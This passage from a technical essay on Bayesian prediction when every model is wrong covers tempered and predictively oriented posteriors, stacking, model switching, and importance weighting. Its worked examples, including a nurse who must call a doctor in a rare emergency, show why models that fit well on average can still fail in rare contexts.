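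The rule then typically picks the smallest value on the grid. In Le's simulations with 80 data points, that value was 0.1, and intervals meant to contain 90% of new observations contained 97% to 99%. They were 1.5 to 1.9 times as wide as intervals from ordinary updating or from an η chosen on held-out data. The proof does not cover models of yes-or-no choices. Le also does not dispute the promising results that Zafar and Nicholls reported for a complex model of how word meanings change.

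### The limit stays where it was

If the ordinary posterior converges to the closest model, a posterior tempered with a fixed η converges to it too. In a finite class, if the log-odds of the closest model grow like $n\Delta$, the tempered log-odds grow like $\eta n\Delta$, which still goes to infinity. For models with adjustable parameters, *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering* (Ray, Avella Medina and Rush, 2026) reviews earlier theorems for fixed learning rates, in which η changes the width of the large-sample posterior but not its center. Mildner extends convergence to tempered posteriors for choices that depend on history. These theorems also allow η to fall over time, provided that $\eta n$ grows faster than $\ln n$.

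Forecasts made with different values of η also soon become almost the same. With a uniform prior on the probability of "yes", the forecast for "yes" after 7 "yes" answers in 10 is 0.667 at η = 1 and 0.633 at η = 0.4. After 700 in 1,000, the forecasts are 0.6996 and 0.6990. In *Predictive performance of power posteriors*, McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024) prove a general version of this result. Tempering can improve predictions in small samples, but it has no meaningful effect once the posterior has concentrated, so the η that predicts best is then not well defined.

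This doesn't contradict the regression results, because the ordinary posterior in the regressions had not yet concentrated at 100 data points. How much data counts as "large" depends on the model class, and in the cue example no amount is enough. η may matter for a predictor that compares thousands of models of one person on a few hundred choices.

The posterior's limit can change if η falls quickly enough as the sample grows. Ray and colleagues tuned η in several ways for a regression that left out one of three predictors. The η chosen by SafeBayes settled near a constant as the sample grew from 100 to 5,000 points. Cross-validation on the averaged forecast chose values that fell roughly as $1/n$, and at that rate the posterior may never concentrate. Cross-validation probably chose such small values because the model's fixed noise level was too low, and uncertainty about the coefficients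 partly compensated by widening the forecasts.

A coarsened posterior can have a similar effect. For the models that give "yes" probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8 and the person who says it 65% of the time, α = 2.6 would keep the odds near 3 to 1 in the long run, and the forecast would be almost exactly 0.65. But this depends on knowing the right α in advance. The same α would give a forecast of about 0.60 for a person who says "yes" 60% of the time, but 0.72 for one who says it 75% of the time and 0.77 for one who says it 90% of the time.

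Wu and Martin ran one test in which even the closest model was far off. They estimated how much a patient's condition must improve before the patient is more likely than not to report feeling better. The model assumed a standard S-shaped curve, but the true curve had a different shape. In the most severe case, SafeBayes intervals contained the right value 75% of the time with 100 patients and 29% with 400. Coverage calibration did no better, at 74% and 24%. More data made the intervals narrower, but they stayed centered in the wrong place. Coverage calibration reached 97% and 96% only after Wu and Martin replaced log loss with the number of wrong guesses, which changes the value that the posterior converges to.

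Tempering can even move the forecast probabilities further from the person's behavior. In the cue example, it returns the weight to the good cue and cuts wrong guesses from 30% to 20%, but it raises the log loss from 0.42 to 0.50 nats per answer. The tempered predictor no longer uses disagreement among the other cues to tell easy questions from hard ones. An imitator that samples answers from the forecast would match the person 68% of the time instead of 70%.

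When a person's habits lie outside the class, tempering helps the posterior converge to the closest model but doesn't improve that model's fit to the person. The best ten-day model of the runner still loses 0.0055 nats per day, whatever the learning rate. A predictor can reduce that loss only by using better models or, if a fixed average of the existing models is closer to the truth than the best single one, by fitting the weights so that the averaged forecast predicts well.

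## Fitting the combined prediction instead of the best single model

Suppose again that a person says "yes" half the time and that two models give "yes" probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9. Either model alone loses 0.51 nats more per choice than a perfect forecast. A fixed, equal-weight average of the two gives "yes" a probability of 0.5, which removes this extra loss. We can easily find these weights by choosing the ones that make the combined forecast most accurate. Bayes' rule instead keeps nearly all the weight on one model or the other, because the log-odds between them follow a random walk. Tempering only makes the steps of that walk smaller.

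### The average of the losses and the loss of the average

Bayes' rule picks the weights $q(\nu)$ that minimize the average of the models' total log losses plus a prior term, the KL divergence $D(q\,\|\,w)$ of the weights from the prior. McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, average the forecasts first and then take the log loss of the result. For independent choices, and divided by their number, the quantity to minimize is then

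$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^n -\ln\Bigl(\sum_\nu q(\nu)\,\nu(x_t)\Bigr) + \frac{1}{n}\,D(q\,\|\,w).$$

Suppose the person says "yes" 60% of the time, and let $q$ be the weight on the 0.9 model. The weighted average of the models' KL errors is linear in $q$, falling from 0.75 nats at $q=0$ to 0.31 at $q=1$, so all the weight goes to the 0.9 model as the prior term fades. The KL error of the averaged forecast is curved in $q$ and reaches its minimum of zero at $q=0.625$, where the forecast is exactly 0.6.

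If the misspecification is harmless, as it is for a person who says "yes" 95% of the time, both objectives choose the 0.9 model.

Ordinary updating treats all the choices as coming from one model drawn at the start, while a fixed average treats each choice as coming from a new draw. The fixed average would describe a person who is equally likely to be in an agreeable or a contrary mood before each choice, whatever their earlier moods.

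### When some average is exactly right

McLatchie and colleagues call it convex recovery when no single model is true but some fixed average of the models is. The 0.1 and 0.9 models allow convex recovery for anyone who says "yes" at a constant rate between those two values. Convex recovery is much harder when the person's behavior depends on context, because the same weights have to work in every context.

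Suppose the person says "yes" 50% of the time on weekdays and 80% of the time at weekends. Neither model distinguishes the days, so no average of them does either. The 0.9 model, the better of the two, loses 0.38 nats per choice. The best average gives "yes" a probability of 0.59 and loses 0.04. Averaging removes most of the error, which makes the misspecification harmful in the earlier sense, but it can't remove all of it.

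Averaging doesn't help predict the runner. Each ten-day model's forecast depends only on the last ten days, so a fixed average of these forecasts is also a ten-day model, and the loss stays at 0.0055 nats per day.

Averaging models' predictions can also fail for quantities such as times. Suppose someone leaves home at about 8:30, give or take five minutes, and two models with the same spread are centered on 8:00 and 9:00. Averaging their predicted distributions gives almost no probability to times near 8:30. Yoo (2018), in *Discussion on Using Stacking to Average Bayesian Predictive Distributions*, notes that a weighted average of forecasts can't reproduce a true distribution that arises in some other way, such as by adding random quantities together.

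*Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with a smaller gap. The data are normally distributed with mean 3.4 and standard deviation 1, and eight models have the same standard deviation but whole-number means from 1 to 8. The closest model has mean 3 and a KL error of 0.08 nats. Averaging the models with means 3 and 4 reduces the error to about 0.01, but the combined distribution is slightly too wide, however much data there is.

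One possible remedy is to let the weights depend on the outcome, so that one forecast can count most for typical values and another for extreme ones. Matano and Irie (2026) do this in *Outcome-dependent density combination by mixture Bayesian predictive synthesis*. They found that in an earlier version of the method, which used bell-shaped weight functions, the fitted weights could become constant as data accumulated.

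### What the predictively oriented posterior guarantees

McLatchie and colleagues call the weights that minimize their objective the predictively oriented (PrO) posterior. Their general definition allows scores other than log loss and multiplies the prior term by $1/\lambda_n$ instead of $1/n$. In their theorems, $\lambda_n$ is roughly $\sqrt{n}$, so the prior's influence fades more slowly than under Bayes' rule. With $\lambda_n = \sqrt{n}$, equal prior weights and 60 "yes" answers in 100, the weight on the 0.9 model is 0.61 and the forecast is 0.587.

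The main theorem assumes independent observations and a prior that doesn't exclude the best average. It compares the PrO posterior with one that averages the models' losses, using the same score for both:

- **One model is true.** The PrO posterior's expected error exceeds the other's by at most a constant times $\ln n/\sqrt{n}$, so any disadvantage disappears with enough data.
- **Misspecification is harmful.** With enough data, the PrO posterior has a strictly lower expected error, which approaches that of the best average.
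- **Convex recovery holds.** The PrO posterior's error goes to zero, while the other posterior keeps the error of the closest single model.

For log loss, the rate $\ln n/\sqrt{n}$ requires extra conditions. If misspecification is harmless, both methods approach the same error, so averaging has no advantage.

Under convex recovery, the forecasts also become calibrated, because the probability they give to any fixed set of outcomes converges to the true probability. With log loss, a region to which the forecast gives 95% probability contains a new outcome about 95% of the time in the long run, even if the region depends on the data. These results are not guaranteed without convex recovery. In the weekday example, the forecast of 0.59 matches the overall share of "yes" answers but is too high on weekdays and too low at weekends.

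Calibration may still be good if the best average is close to the truth. McLatchie and colleagues predicted the redshifts of about 78,000 galaxies and quasars with a regression whose error distribution had tails that were too thin. The PrO posterior's intervals had much better coverage than those from ordinary updating.

### Mixed reasons and golf putts

In one simulated regression, a coefficient was either 2 or −2, with equal probability for each data point. Similarly, a person might stay at work longer after coffee on some days and leave earlier on others. The model used a single value for all data points, but averaging the predictive distributions of two versions of it gave exactly the right distribution. After 500 data points, the PrO posterior predicted new points better than a posterior that averaged losses. It also did better when heavy-tailed noise made exact recovery impossible.

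Another simulation is like predicting whether someone will accept an invitation when they decide by distance half the time and by cost the other half. If distance and cost favor the same answer, that answer is certain, and if they conflict, the odds are even. In the simulation, ordinary logistic regression fit a single line dividing "yes" from "no" and was overconfident where the two considerations conflicted. The PrO posterior combined several dividing lines, and its KL error was close to zero after 1,000 observations. As in the example with the endless list of cues, disagreement among the models shows which cases are uncertain.

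McLatchie and colleagues also analyzed 5,988 putts by professional golfers, using a model in which the log-odds of success change steadily with distance. Ordinary updating concentrated on one value for the effect of distance. The PrO posterior had two peaks, and the researchers suggest there may be two groups of golfers, whose results differ most at middle distances.

That interpretation goes beyond the data, which include only the distance and outcome of each putt. An average of two curves fits better than one curve of the assumed shape, but a single curve of another shape could fit equally well. The same ambiguity arises with a person who says "yes" half the time. Equal weights on the 0.1 and 0.9 models fit both someone with two moods and someone who is undecided, and if the answers are independent, no amount of data can distinguish the two.

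### The price of fitting the average

For log loss, the PrO weights satisfy

$$q(\nu) \;\propto\; w_\nu \exp\left(\frac{\lambda_n}{n}\sum_{t=1}^n \frac{\nu(x_t)}{\sum_{\nu'} q(\nu')\,\nu'(x_t)}\right).$$

A model receives credit for each choice in proportion to how much more probability it gave that choice than the average did. But the average depends on the weights, so $q$ appears on both sides of the equation. A new choice changes the average and therefore the credit for every earlier choice. Unlike with Bayes' rule, a predictor generally can't compute the new weights from only the old weights and the latest choice.

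With a finite list of models, the weights can be updated after each choice by a different method. *Soft-Bayes* (2019) analyzes a rule that moves the weights a small fraction of the way towards the values Bayes' rule would give. For two models and 1,000 choices, the fraction with the best guarantee is about 2%. Starting from equal weights, a "yes" then raises the weight of the 0.9 model from 0.5 to 0.507, compared with 0.9 under Bayes' rule. With $N$ models and $T$ choices, the total loss exceeds that of the best fixed average by at most $2\sqrt{TN\ln N} + \ln N$ on any sequence. This is 75 nats for the two models, while using either one alone would lose about 511 nats more than the average. The bound gets worse quickly as the list grows. With 1,000 models, each of which is the best forecaster at least once, it is about 5,300 nats, whereas giving even odds on 1,000 yes-or-no questions would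 lose only 693 nats in total.

The PrO posterior's guaranteed convergence is also slower than the usual rate for a correct model. If one setting of a model's adjustable numbers is true, the distance from it typically shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$ under ordinary updating. The corresponding guarantee for the PrO posterior is $n^{-1/4}$, so, ignoring constants, it takes 10,000 choices to guarantee the precision that ordinary updating typically reaches with 100. McLatchie and colleagues attribute the slower rate to the choice of $\lambda_n$, which would also give $n^{-1/4}$ for a posterior that averages losses.

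If the models have parameters, the posterior has no formula, so a computer has to approximate it. The 2025 method uses a set of "particles", each one a setting of the model's parameters, and moves them in small, partly random steps that depend on where the other particles are. It requires careful tuning, and simple versions are infeasible for models with many parameters.

McLatchie, Sharrock and colleagues (2026), in *Markov chain Monte Carlo for predictively oriented posteriors*, found a simpler approach. For a fixed number $m$ of particles $\nu_1, \dots, \nu_m$ and log loss, they sample from

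$$\prod_{t=1}^n \Bigl(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^m \nu_j(x_t)\Bigr)^{\alpha}\;\prod_{j=1}^m w(\nu_j), \qquad \alpha = \frac{m\lambda_n}{n},$$

where $w$ is the prior density. This is the ordinary formula for a posterior, raised to a power and applied to an equally weighted average of $m$ models. Standard sampling programs can therefore handle it. Under certain conditions, using finitely many particles adds an error to the forecast that shrinks like $1/m$.

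They tested the method on crime statistics from 85 regions of France in the 1830s. With only 16 particles, it predicted crime in a left-out region better than ordinary updating did. With 256 particles, a general-purpose sampler took about four hours to produce 4,000 draws, while a specialized one, which can update all the particles in parallel, took about two minutes. The specialized sampler requires α to be a whole number.

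Researchers have begun to extend the idea to other models. *Predictively Oriented Gaussian Process Posteriors* (Lau, Knoblauch and Sharrock, 2026) applies it to Gaussian processes, which are flexible models of curves, and reports better calibration than with the standard method when the model is wrong. *Predictively-Oriented Kalman Filtering* (2026) applies it to models with a hidden state that changes over time. This matters for predicting people because the 2025 theorems assume independent data.

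### Stacking a short list of models

Stacking is an older and simpler way to fit an average. Yao and colleagues first fit each model separately. They then choose fixed weights $w_1,\dots,w_K$ that sum to one and maximize

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \ln \sum_{k=1}^K w_k\, p_k(x_i \mid x_{-i}),$$

where $p_k(x_i \mid x_{-i})$ is the probability that model $k$ gives observation $i$ after fitting all the other observations. Leaving out the observation prevents a flexible model from gaining weight by memorizing it. Stacking weights whole fitted models, while the PrO posterior weights every setting within a model, and stacking has no prior term.

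Yao and colleagues tested 15 models that each used a different one of 15 relevant predictors. Stacking predicted better than ordinary Bayesian averaging and the other methods they tried, and in large samples the Bayesian average did no better than a single model. Duplicate models also have little effect on stacking. When Yao and colleagues added more and more copies of the model with mean 4 to their list of eight, Bayesian averaging put more weight on that model and predicted worse, while stacking's forecasts hardly changed.

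Another option is to fit the models and their weights together in one large mixture model. In a test with three models and 4 to 50 observations, this took about 30 times as long as stacking and predicted less well.

Stacking can be unstable in small samples. Yao and colleagues found that their estimates of predictive accuracy were poor with fewer than five observations per parameter. Leaving out observations also doesn't protect against luck when the models have no parameters to fit. A fixed rule that happens to match all of a person's past answers gets the same score whether or not an answer is left out. Stacking thousands of such rules on a few hundred choices could therefore favor lucky models too.

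### Letting the best model change

A fixed average can't adapt if different models predict best at different times. *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner* (van Erven, Grünwald and de Rooij, 2008) gives an example in which two models predict each character of Oscar Wilde's novel *The Picture of Dorian Gray*, one using the previous character and the other using the previous two. The simpler model has fewer probabilities to learn, so it predicts better for about the first 100,000 characters and builds up a lead of about 28,000 nats.

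After that, the larger model predicted better, but the Bayesian mixture kept following the simpler one until the larger model had made up its deficit, at about 310,000 characters. This delay increased the mixture's loss by an average of 0.13 nats per character. The same could happen when predicting a person's behavior if a simple model of overall frequencies does well at first and a detailed model of habits needs more data.

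Their solution, the switch distribution, is a Bayesian mixture over schedules. Each schedule lists which model to use first, when to change and which model to use next. On the novel, its forecasts began to follow the larger model's almost as soon as that model predicted better. The method updates sequentially, and its computing time grows in proportion to the number of observations times the number of models. If one of the models is true, the method eventually selects it under fairly broad conditions. According to *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019), the method's prediction error when choosing between two models is within a factor of about $\ln\ln n$ of the best possible.

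If the ordinary mixture's assumptions were true, the chance of another predictor beating it by 28,000 nats would be essentially zero. Some Bayesians told van Erven and colleagues that such a gain only shows that the models or priors are bad and need replacing. The researchers replied that better models are welcome, but people often have to work with wrong ones and should then use them as well as possible.

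The switch distribution is meant for a source that stays the same while the models learn at different speeds. In its proposed version, switching models becomes less likely as data accumulate. An older method called fixed share is a more natural choice for a person whose habits change, because it keeps the probability of a switch the same at every step.

Suppose a person says "yes" 90% of the time in one mood and 10% in the other, each mood lasts for 100 answers, and there is one model for each mood. Always using the right model would lose 0.33 nats per answer, and averaging the two models equally would lose 0.69. Ordinary Bayesian updating loses about 1.20, because after 100 answers in one mood it takes about another 100 in the other to bring the log-odds between the models back to zero. Fixed share applies Bayes' rule after each answer and then moves, say, 1% of each model's weight to the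 other model. Three unexpected answers in a row are then enough to change which model has more weight, and the long-run loss is at most about 0.38 nats per answer.

If the person's mood changes at random before every answer, the fixed average is exactly right. Fixed share does worse, because it follows chance runs of "yes" or "no".

The PrO posterior has the opposite weakness, because its weights don't depend on the date. McLatchie and colleagues (2026) simulated an epidemic whose infection rate fell after a lockdown, and fitted a model with a constant rate. The PrO posterior had two peaks, one at the rate before the lockdown and one at the rate after it. Its forecast was less confidently wrong than the one from ordinary updating, but the old rate still affects forecasts made after the lockdown.

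Neither approach helps much with a person who always alternates between "yes" and "no". The fixed average still loses 0.69 nats per answer. Switching between the 0.9 and 0.1 models at every answer would give good forecasts, but if the prior chance of a switch is 1%, each switch adds 4.6 nats to a schedule's loss. A model that looks at the previous answer would predict this person almost perfectly. The runner's streaks also require a different model.

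## Rare but important choices

Stacking, switching and the PrO posterior can all improve on Bayes' rule, but like Bayes' rule they usually score forecasts by log loss over all of a person's choices. Log loss doesn't depend on what is at stake in a choice, and rare situations contribute little to the total. A model can therefore have the lowest loss in its class and still be badly wrong about what a person does in an emergency.

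### How the divergence weighs contexts

A context is the situation, including relevant history, in which a person makes a choice. Suppose that cases are independent and that context $c$ occurs with probability $\rho(c)$. The person then chooses act $a$ with probability $\mu(a\mid c)$, and a model $\nu$ gives that act the probability $\nu(a\mid c)$. The model's expected extra log loss per case is

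$$\bar D(\nu) = \sum_c \rho(c)\, D_c(\nu), \qquad D_c(\nu) = \sum_a \mu(a\mid c)\,\ln\frac{\mu(a\mid c)}{\nu(a\mid c)}.$$

The closest model is the one with the smallest $\bar D$, the average of its errors in each context, weighted by how often that context occurs.

Harm adds up differently. If act $a$ in context $c$ does an amount of harm $L(c,a)$, an imitator that samples from $\nu$ does more harm per case than the person by

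$$\sum_c \rho(c) \sum_a \bigl(\nu(a\mid c) - \mu(a\mid c)\bigr)\, L(c,a).$$

Both formulas include frequency, but only the second includes $L$, so a rare context with very harmful acts can account for nearly all of the extra harm and almost none of $\bar D$.

The difference disappears if the class contains an exact model, because every $D_c$ is then zero for that model. A small average error guarantees much less. If $\bar D$ is at most $\varepsilon$, the error in context $c$ can still be as large as $\varepsilon/\rho(c)$, which is $1{,}000\,\varepsilon$ for a context that occurs once in 1,000 cases. Pinsker's inequality limits the gap between two probabilities of the same event to $\sqrt{D/2}$. For this bound to guarantee that a forecast in a one-in-1,000 context is within five percentage points of the truth, the average error has to be below 0.000005 nats per case.

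### The nurse and the emergency

Suppose a nurse calls a doctor in 2% of routine cases and in 95% of emergencies, and one case in 1,000 is an emergency. A context-blind model assigns the same probability to a call in every case. The closest such model uses the overall rate, 0.999 × 0.02 + 0.001 × 0.95, or about 2.1%. It loses 3.5 nats per emergency, because the nurse usually calls and the model gives a call a probability of only 2.1%. Averaged over all cases, that loss is 0.0035 nats, and the error in routine cases adds almost nothing.

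Suppose the mixture also includes a cautious model that is exact in emergencies but 0.005 nats worse than the context-blind model in routine cases. It might assign a 3.7% probability to calling in a routine case. Averaged over all cases, it loses 0.0050 nats on routine cases and gains 0.0035 on emergencies, so the log-odds move against it by about 0.0015 per case. After 10,000 cases, the expected log-odds are 15 in favor of the context-blind model, or odds of more than 3 million to 1. Even then, the cautious model is ahead in about 15% of runs, mostly those with unusually many emergencies.

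Those 10,000 cases include about ten emergencies. An imitator that samples from the context-blind model fails to call in nearly all of them, while the nurse usually misses at most one. An imitator that uses the cautious model responds to emergencies as the nurse does, but makes about 170 more calls than the nurse in routine cases. The cautious imitator does less harm than the context-blind one if missing an emergency is at least 18 times as bad as an unnecessary call. Most people would probably say the ratio is far higher.

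The lasting error comes from having to choose between models that are each wrong in at least one context. Rarity alone would only delay learning. Suppose a third model is exact in both contexts and has a prior weight of $2^{-20}$. It gains 0.0035 nats per case on the context-blind model, so it makes up its initial deficit of 13.9 nats after about 4,000 cases, or four emergencies.

The earlier repairs don't change that choice. Tempering with a fixed learning rate leaves the same model with the most weight. The PrO posterior can average models, but McLatchie and colleagues explain that its weights reflect how common each kind of data is. If the class contains two context-blind models with call rates of 2% and 95%, the best average gives the 95% model a weight of 0.001 and again forecasts 2.1% in every case.

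A better fit can lead to worse decisions even when no context is especially rare. *Decision-Focused Learning* (Liu, 2026) describes a traveler who chooses between a road with a fixed cost of 1 and a road whose cost depends on a number $x$ that summarizes conditions. The second road becomes cheaper at about $x = 1$. The straight line that best fits the cost data puts this point at $x = 4$, while a line with a worse overall fit puts it in the right place. KL divergence from the old costs can also be large when the best choice stays the same, for example if the second road becomes even more expensive under conditions in which it was already the worse choice.

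### Three kinds of error

The nurse example shows routine behavior carried into an emergency. KL divergence weights the two contexts by frequency, so it gives less weight to errors in emergencies, which are rarer. But the conflict between the contexts arises because the models can't set separate call rates for routine cases and emergencies. If they could, improving the fit in one context would not worsen it in the other.

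A second kind of error is **putting probability on acts the person would never take**. It arises partly because KL divergence is infinite for a model that rules out something the person does but hardly penalizes the opposite mistake. An otherwise accurate model that puts 1% of its probability on such acts loses only about 0.01 nats per choice.

Suppose a nurse has 20 possible acts, takes the usual one 99% of the time, takes one of two harmless alternatives the rest of the time, and would never take the other 17. Each model in the class gives the usual act some probability and divides the remainder evenly over the other 19. The closest model correctly gives the usual act 99%, but it gives 17/19 of the remaining 1% to acts the nurse would never take. Over 10,000 choices, an imitator that follows this model takes such an act about 89 times, even though the model's error is only 0.02 nats per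 choice. A class that could learn a separate probability for each act would not have this error in the long run, so here too the shape of the class is part of the cause.

The third kind of error is **a compromise between two sensible acts**. When an obstacle blocks the road, a driver swerves about two meters to the left or right, equally often, with a standard deviation of 0.3 meters around each. The car hits the obstacle if it swerves less than one meter, which happens less than once in 2,000 swerves. Suppose the class contains every normal distribution. The closest one has the same mean and variance as the driver's swerves, so it is centered on driving straight ahead, with a standard deviation of 2.02 meters. An imitator that samples from it hits the obstacle 38% of the time. If the class contains only normal distributions with a standard deviation of 0.3 meters, an imitator that samples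 from the closest one hits the obstacle 99.9% of the time.

This error occurs because every model in the class must have a single peak. If "left", "straight" and "right" were separate options, a model could give "left" and "right" a probability of one half each. An equal average of two normal distributions, one centered on each side, is also exactly right, so the PrO posterior can fix this problem, though it can't fix the nurse's.

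When the model can have only one peak, the direction of the KL divergence determines where the peak goes. With the spread fixed, a peak at driving straight has a divergence of 22 nats. A peak at swerving left has a divergence of 44 nats, because it gives almost no probability to half of what the driver does. Minimizing the reverse divergence, which takes the expectation under the model, would instead put the peak at a swerve to one side. The resulting model would predict the driver poorly, but a car that followed it would avoid the obstacle.

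The reverse divergence isn't always safer, though. *Approximate inference for the loss-calibrated Bayesian* (Lacoste-Julien, Huszár and Ghahramani, 2011) gives the example of a nuclear plant operator who is unsure of the plant's temperature. The operator's beliefs have a large peak at a safe temperature and a small one near the critical temperature. If these beliefs are approximated by a single normal distribution, minimizing the reverse divergence places it on the large peak and leaves out the small one. Minimizing the divergence in the usual direction gives a wider distribution, but it still underestimates the danger enough to lead to the wrong decision about whether to shut the plant down.

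### How slowly the data show the error

A run of 1,000 cases has a 37% chance of containing no emergency, and it takes about 3,000 cases to have a 95% chance of at least one. Until one occurs, the data contain no direct evidence about what the nurse does in an emergency. Meanwhile, the cautious model falls behind by about 5 nats per 1,000 routine cases, and a single emergency recovers only 3.5 nats of that on average.

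Overall scores aren't much help either. The context-blind model loses about 0.102 nats per case, of which 0.0035 is avoidable. The loss varies from case to case because it is nearly 4 nats whenever the nurse calls. Even if an analyst knew the lowest achievable loss, the avoidable part would be only about twice the sampling error after 100,000 cases. The model also passes an overall calibration check, since it always forecasts 2.1% and the nurse calls in 2.1% of cases.

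The error is easy to see once someone separates the emergencies from the other cases. If the nurse calls in all of the first three emergencies, the context-blind model assigns that result a probability of about 9 in a million. It takes about 3,000 cases on average to see three emergencies, so the main obstacle is often knowing which cases to check. If nobody checks until the imitator is in use, the first clear evidence of the error may be an emergency in which the imitator didn't call.

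### Giving important cases more weight

One remedy is to give rare but important cases more weight. Importance weighting raises each choice's likelihood to a power $r(c)$ that depends on the context:

$$w^{(r)}_\nu(x_{1:n}) \;\propto\; w_\nu \prod_{t=1}^n \nu(x_t\mid c_t)^{\,r(c_t)}.$$

This is like tempering with a separate learning rate for each context, except that the rates can exceed 1. In the long run, it favors the model with the smallest $\sum_c \rho(c)\,r(c)\,D_c(\nu)$. If routine cases keep a weight of 1, a weight of about 1.4 on emergencies is enough to put the cautious model ahead of the context-blind one. With a weight of 10, the expected log-odds after 10,000 cases are about 300 in favor of the cautious model.

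In *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, Shimodaira (2000) studied this method for covariate shift, in which contexts occur with different frequencies in the data and in later use, but the responses within each context stay the same. If the model class is wrong, the best weight in large samples is the context's frequency in use divided by its frequency in the data. If the class is right, the best weight is the same for every case. For moderate samples, the best choice lies in between. The same mathematics applies when frequencies don't change but some contexts matter more, because giving emergencies a weight of 10 has the same effect on the target as making them ten times as common.

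Weighting changes which errors a class makes, but it can't add an ability that none of the models have. If the class contains only context-blind models and emergencies have a weight of 1,000, the closest model assigns a 49% probability to calling in every case. An imitator would make about 465 unnecessary calls per 1,000 routine cases and still miss half of the emergencies.

Large weights also make the result depend on very few observations. A standard formula for the effective sample size divides the square of the total weight by the sum of the squared weights. With ten emergencies among 10,000 cases, this gives about 9,300 if each emergency has a weight of 10, 1,100 if the weight is 100, and 40 if it is 1,000. But the posterior counts ten emergencies with a weight of 1,000 as 10,000 independent ones, so it can be far too confident. The overall scale of the weights therefore needs separate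 calibration, as Jewson notes for loss functions in general.

Several variants shrink large weights. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) describes raising each weight to a power λ between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.5, a weight of 1,000 becomes about 32. Another variant replaces the denominator of the frequency ratio with an average of the two frequencies, which caps the weights. If the average gives the frequency in use a share of one tenth, no weight can exceed 10.

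It is hard to know how much to soften the weights. Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, fit a linear regression at several values of λ, from no correction to full correction, and average the fits using weights chosen from the data. If the class is wrong, this does as well in large samples as the best possible average of those fits. If the class is right, a penalty shifts the average towards the uncorrected fit. The method needs a sample of contexts from the situation where the model will be used, but not the responses to them.

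Weighting is unnecessary if the class is right. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023) prove that, for many parametric classes, no method improves on the worst case of ordinary, unweighted fitting by more than a constant factor. They also show that weighted fitting is optimal in some cases where the class is wrong, but their guarantee for it requires a fixed limit on how many times more common any context can become.

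### Small errors that collect in one place

A model class that is approximately right can still produce a large error in a rare context. Weighting may therefore still be needed even if, as Ge and colleagues also argue, large modern models are flexible enough to be approximately right. Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy (2024) prove that such errors can occur with least-squares fitting, which picks the model with the lowest average squared error, in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose some model in the class is within $\varepsilon$ of the truth in every context, and some contexts are $C$ times as common in use as in the training data. Even with unlimited data, the fitted model's squared error in use can be almost $C\varepsilon^2$, although the class contains a model whose squared error is at most $\varepsilon^2$. They call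 this misspecification amplification.

Their proof uses a class of just two models, which we can adapt to the nurse. One model is evenly wrong, off by 1.5 percentage points in every case. The other is lopsided. It is exact in routine cases, but in emergencies it forecasts a 48% chance of a call instead of 95%. The average squared error is 0.000225 for the evenly wrong model and 0.000221 for the lopsided one, so least squares picks the lopsided model however much data there is. If the evenly wrong model's forecast in routine cases is 3.5%, log loss favors the lopsided model even more strongly, at 0.0005 nats per case against 0.0039 for the evenly wrong model.

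Amortila and colleagues propose a method that avoids this without knowing which contexts will become common. It compares each pair of models only on cases where their predictions differ by more than a threshold of at least $3\varepsilon$, and picks the model that does best in its worst comparison. In the nurse example, the threshold is 4.5 points. The two models differ by 1.5 points in routine cases, so the method ignores those cases and picks the evenly wrong model, which does better on the emergencies. With enough data, the method's squared error is at most $17\varepsilon^2$, whatever $C$ is.

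This guarantee requires a model that is nearly right in every context, so it doesn't apply if all the models are context-blind. The amount of data needed still grows in proportion to $C$, because the comparison has to include some emergencies. The method also appears computationally intractable, because removing cases makes the quantity to minimize jump as the models change. For now, the method mainly shows that the data can contain enough information to avoid the error, even when ordinary fitting doesn't use it.

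### Fitting to the consequences

If someone can assign a loss to each mistake, a predictor can use those losses directly. Loss-calibrated inference does this when a predictor can't compute its exact posterior. Such predictors usually replace the posterior with a simpler distribution that is close to it in KL divergence. *Variational Bayesian Decision-making for Continuous Utilities* (2019) points out that standard approximations don't guarantee accuracy where a decision depends on it most. Lacoste-Julien and colleagues instead look for a simple distribution that leads to a decision with low expected loss under the exact posterior. In their power plant example, this distribution describes the temperature poorly overall but leads to the same decision as the exact posterior.

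The gains in the experiments were modest. Each method was tested on 100 small generated classification problems, and its excess loss was measured on a scale from 0, for the best decisions under the exact posterior, to 1, for always doing the opposite. When one kind of mistake was penalized about five times as heavily as the other, loss calibration reduced the excess loss from 0.0099 to 0.0084. When it was penalized 20 times as heavily, the excess loss hardly changed, from 0.1891 to 0.1890. A more accurate standard approximation that ignored the penalties did much better, with excess losses of 0.0011 in the first case and 0.0033 in the second.

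Loss calibration also uses the exact posterior as its standard, so it corrects approximation errors but not errors that arise because every model in the class is wrong. If every model of the nurse ignores context, the exact posterior gives the same forecast in emergencies as in routine cases, and so does a perfect approximation to it.

Decision-focused learning does address errors of the class, because it selects the model that would have led to the lowest loss on past cases if someone had acted on its forecasts. In the nurse example, it would select the cautious model whenever a missed emergency is more than 18 times as bad as an unnecessary call.

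*Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2025) compares fitting by likelihood with fitting by decision loss, meaning the loss from the decisions a forecast leads to. Fitting by decision loss is less likely to lead to high-loss decisions when the model class is clearly wrong, but fitting by likelihood can be better when the class is nearly right. Liu explains that decision losses discard much of the information in the data. A case in which every plausible forecast leads to the same decision does not affect the fit, although it could still help to identify a correct model. Fitting by decision loss is also harder to compute, because a small change in a forecast usually leaves the decision unchanged but occasionally reverses it.

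An imitator faces a further difficulty, because one reason to imitate a person is that nobody has written down how good or bad each act is in each situation. Someone with a complete list could build a system that chooses the best acts directly, without predicting the nurse. A rough list may still be enough for choosing among models. In the nurse example, any weight above about 1.4 gives the right ranking, so it is enough to know that emergencies matter considerably more than routine cases.

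### Collecting rare cases on purpose

Giving ten emergencies more weight doesn't add any information about emergencies. A hospital could instead assemble records of 500 emergencies and 9,500 routine cases. This would affect the choice between models about as much as giving each of the ten emergencies a weight of 50, but the evidence would come from 500 emergencies, so no single case dominates the result.

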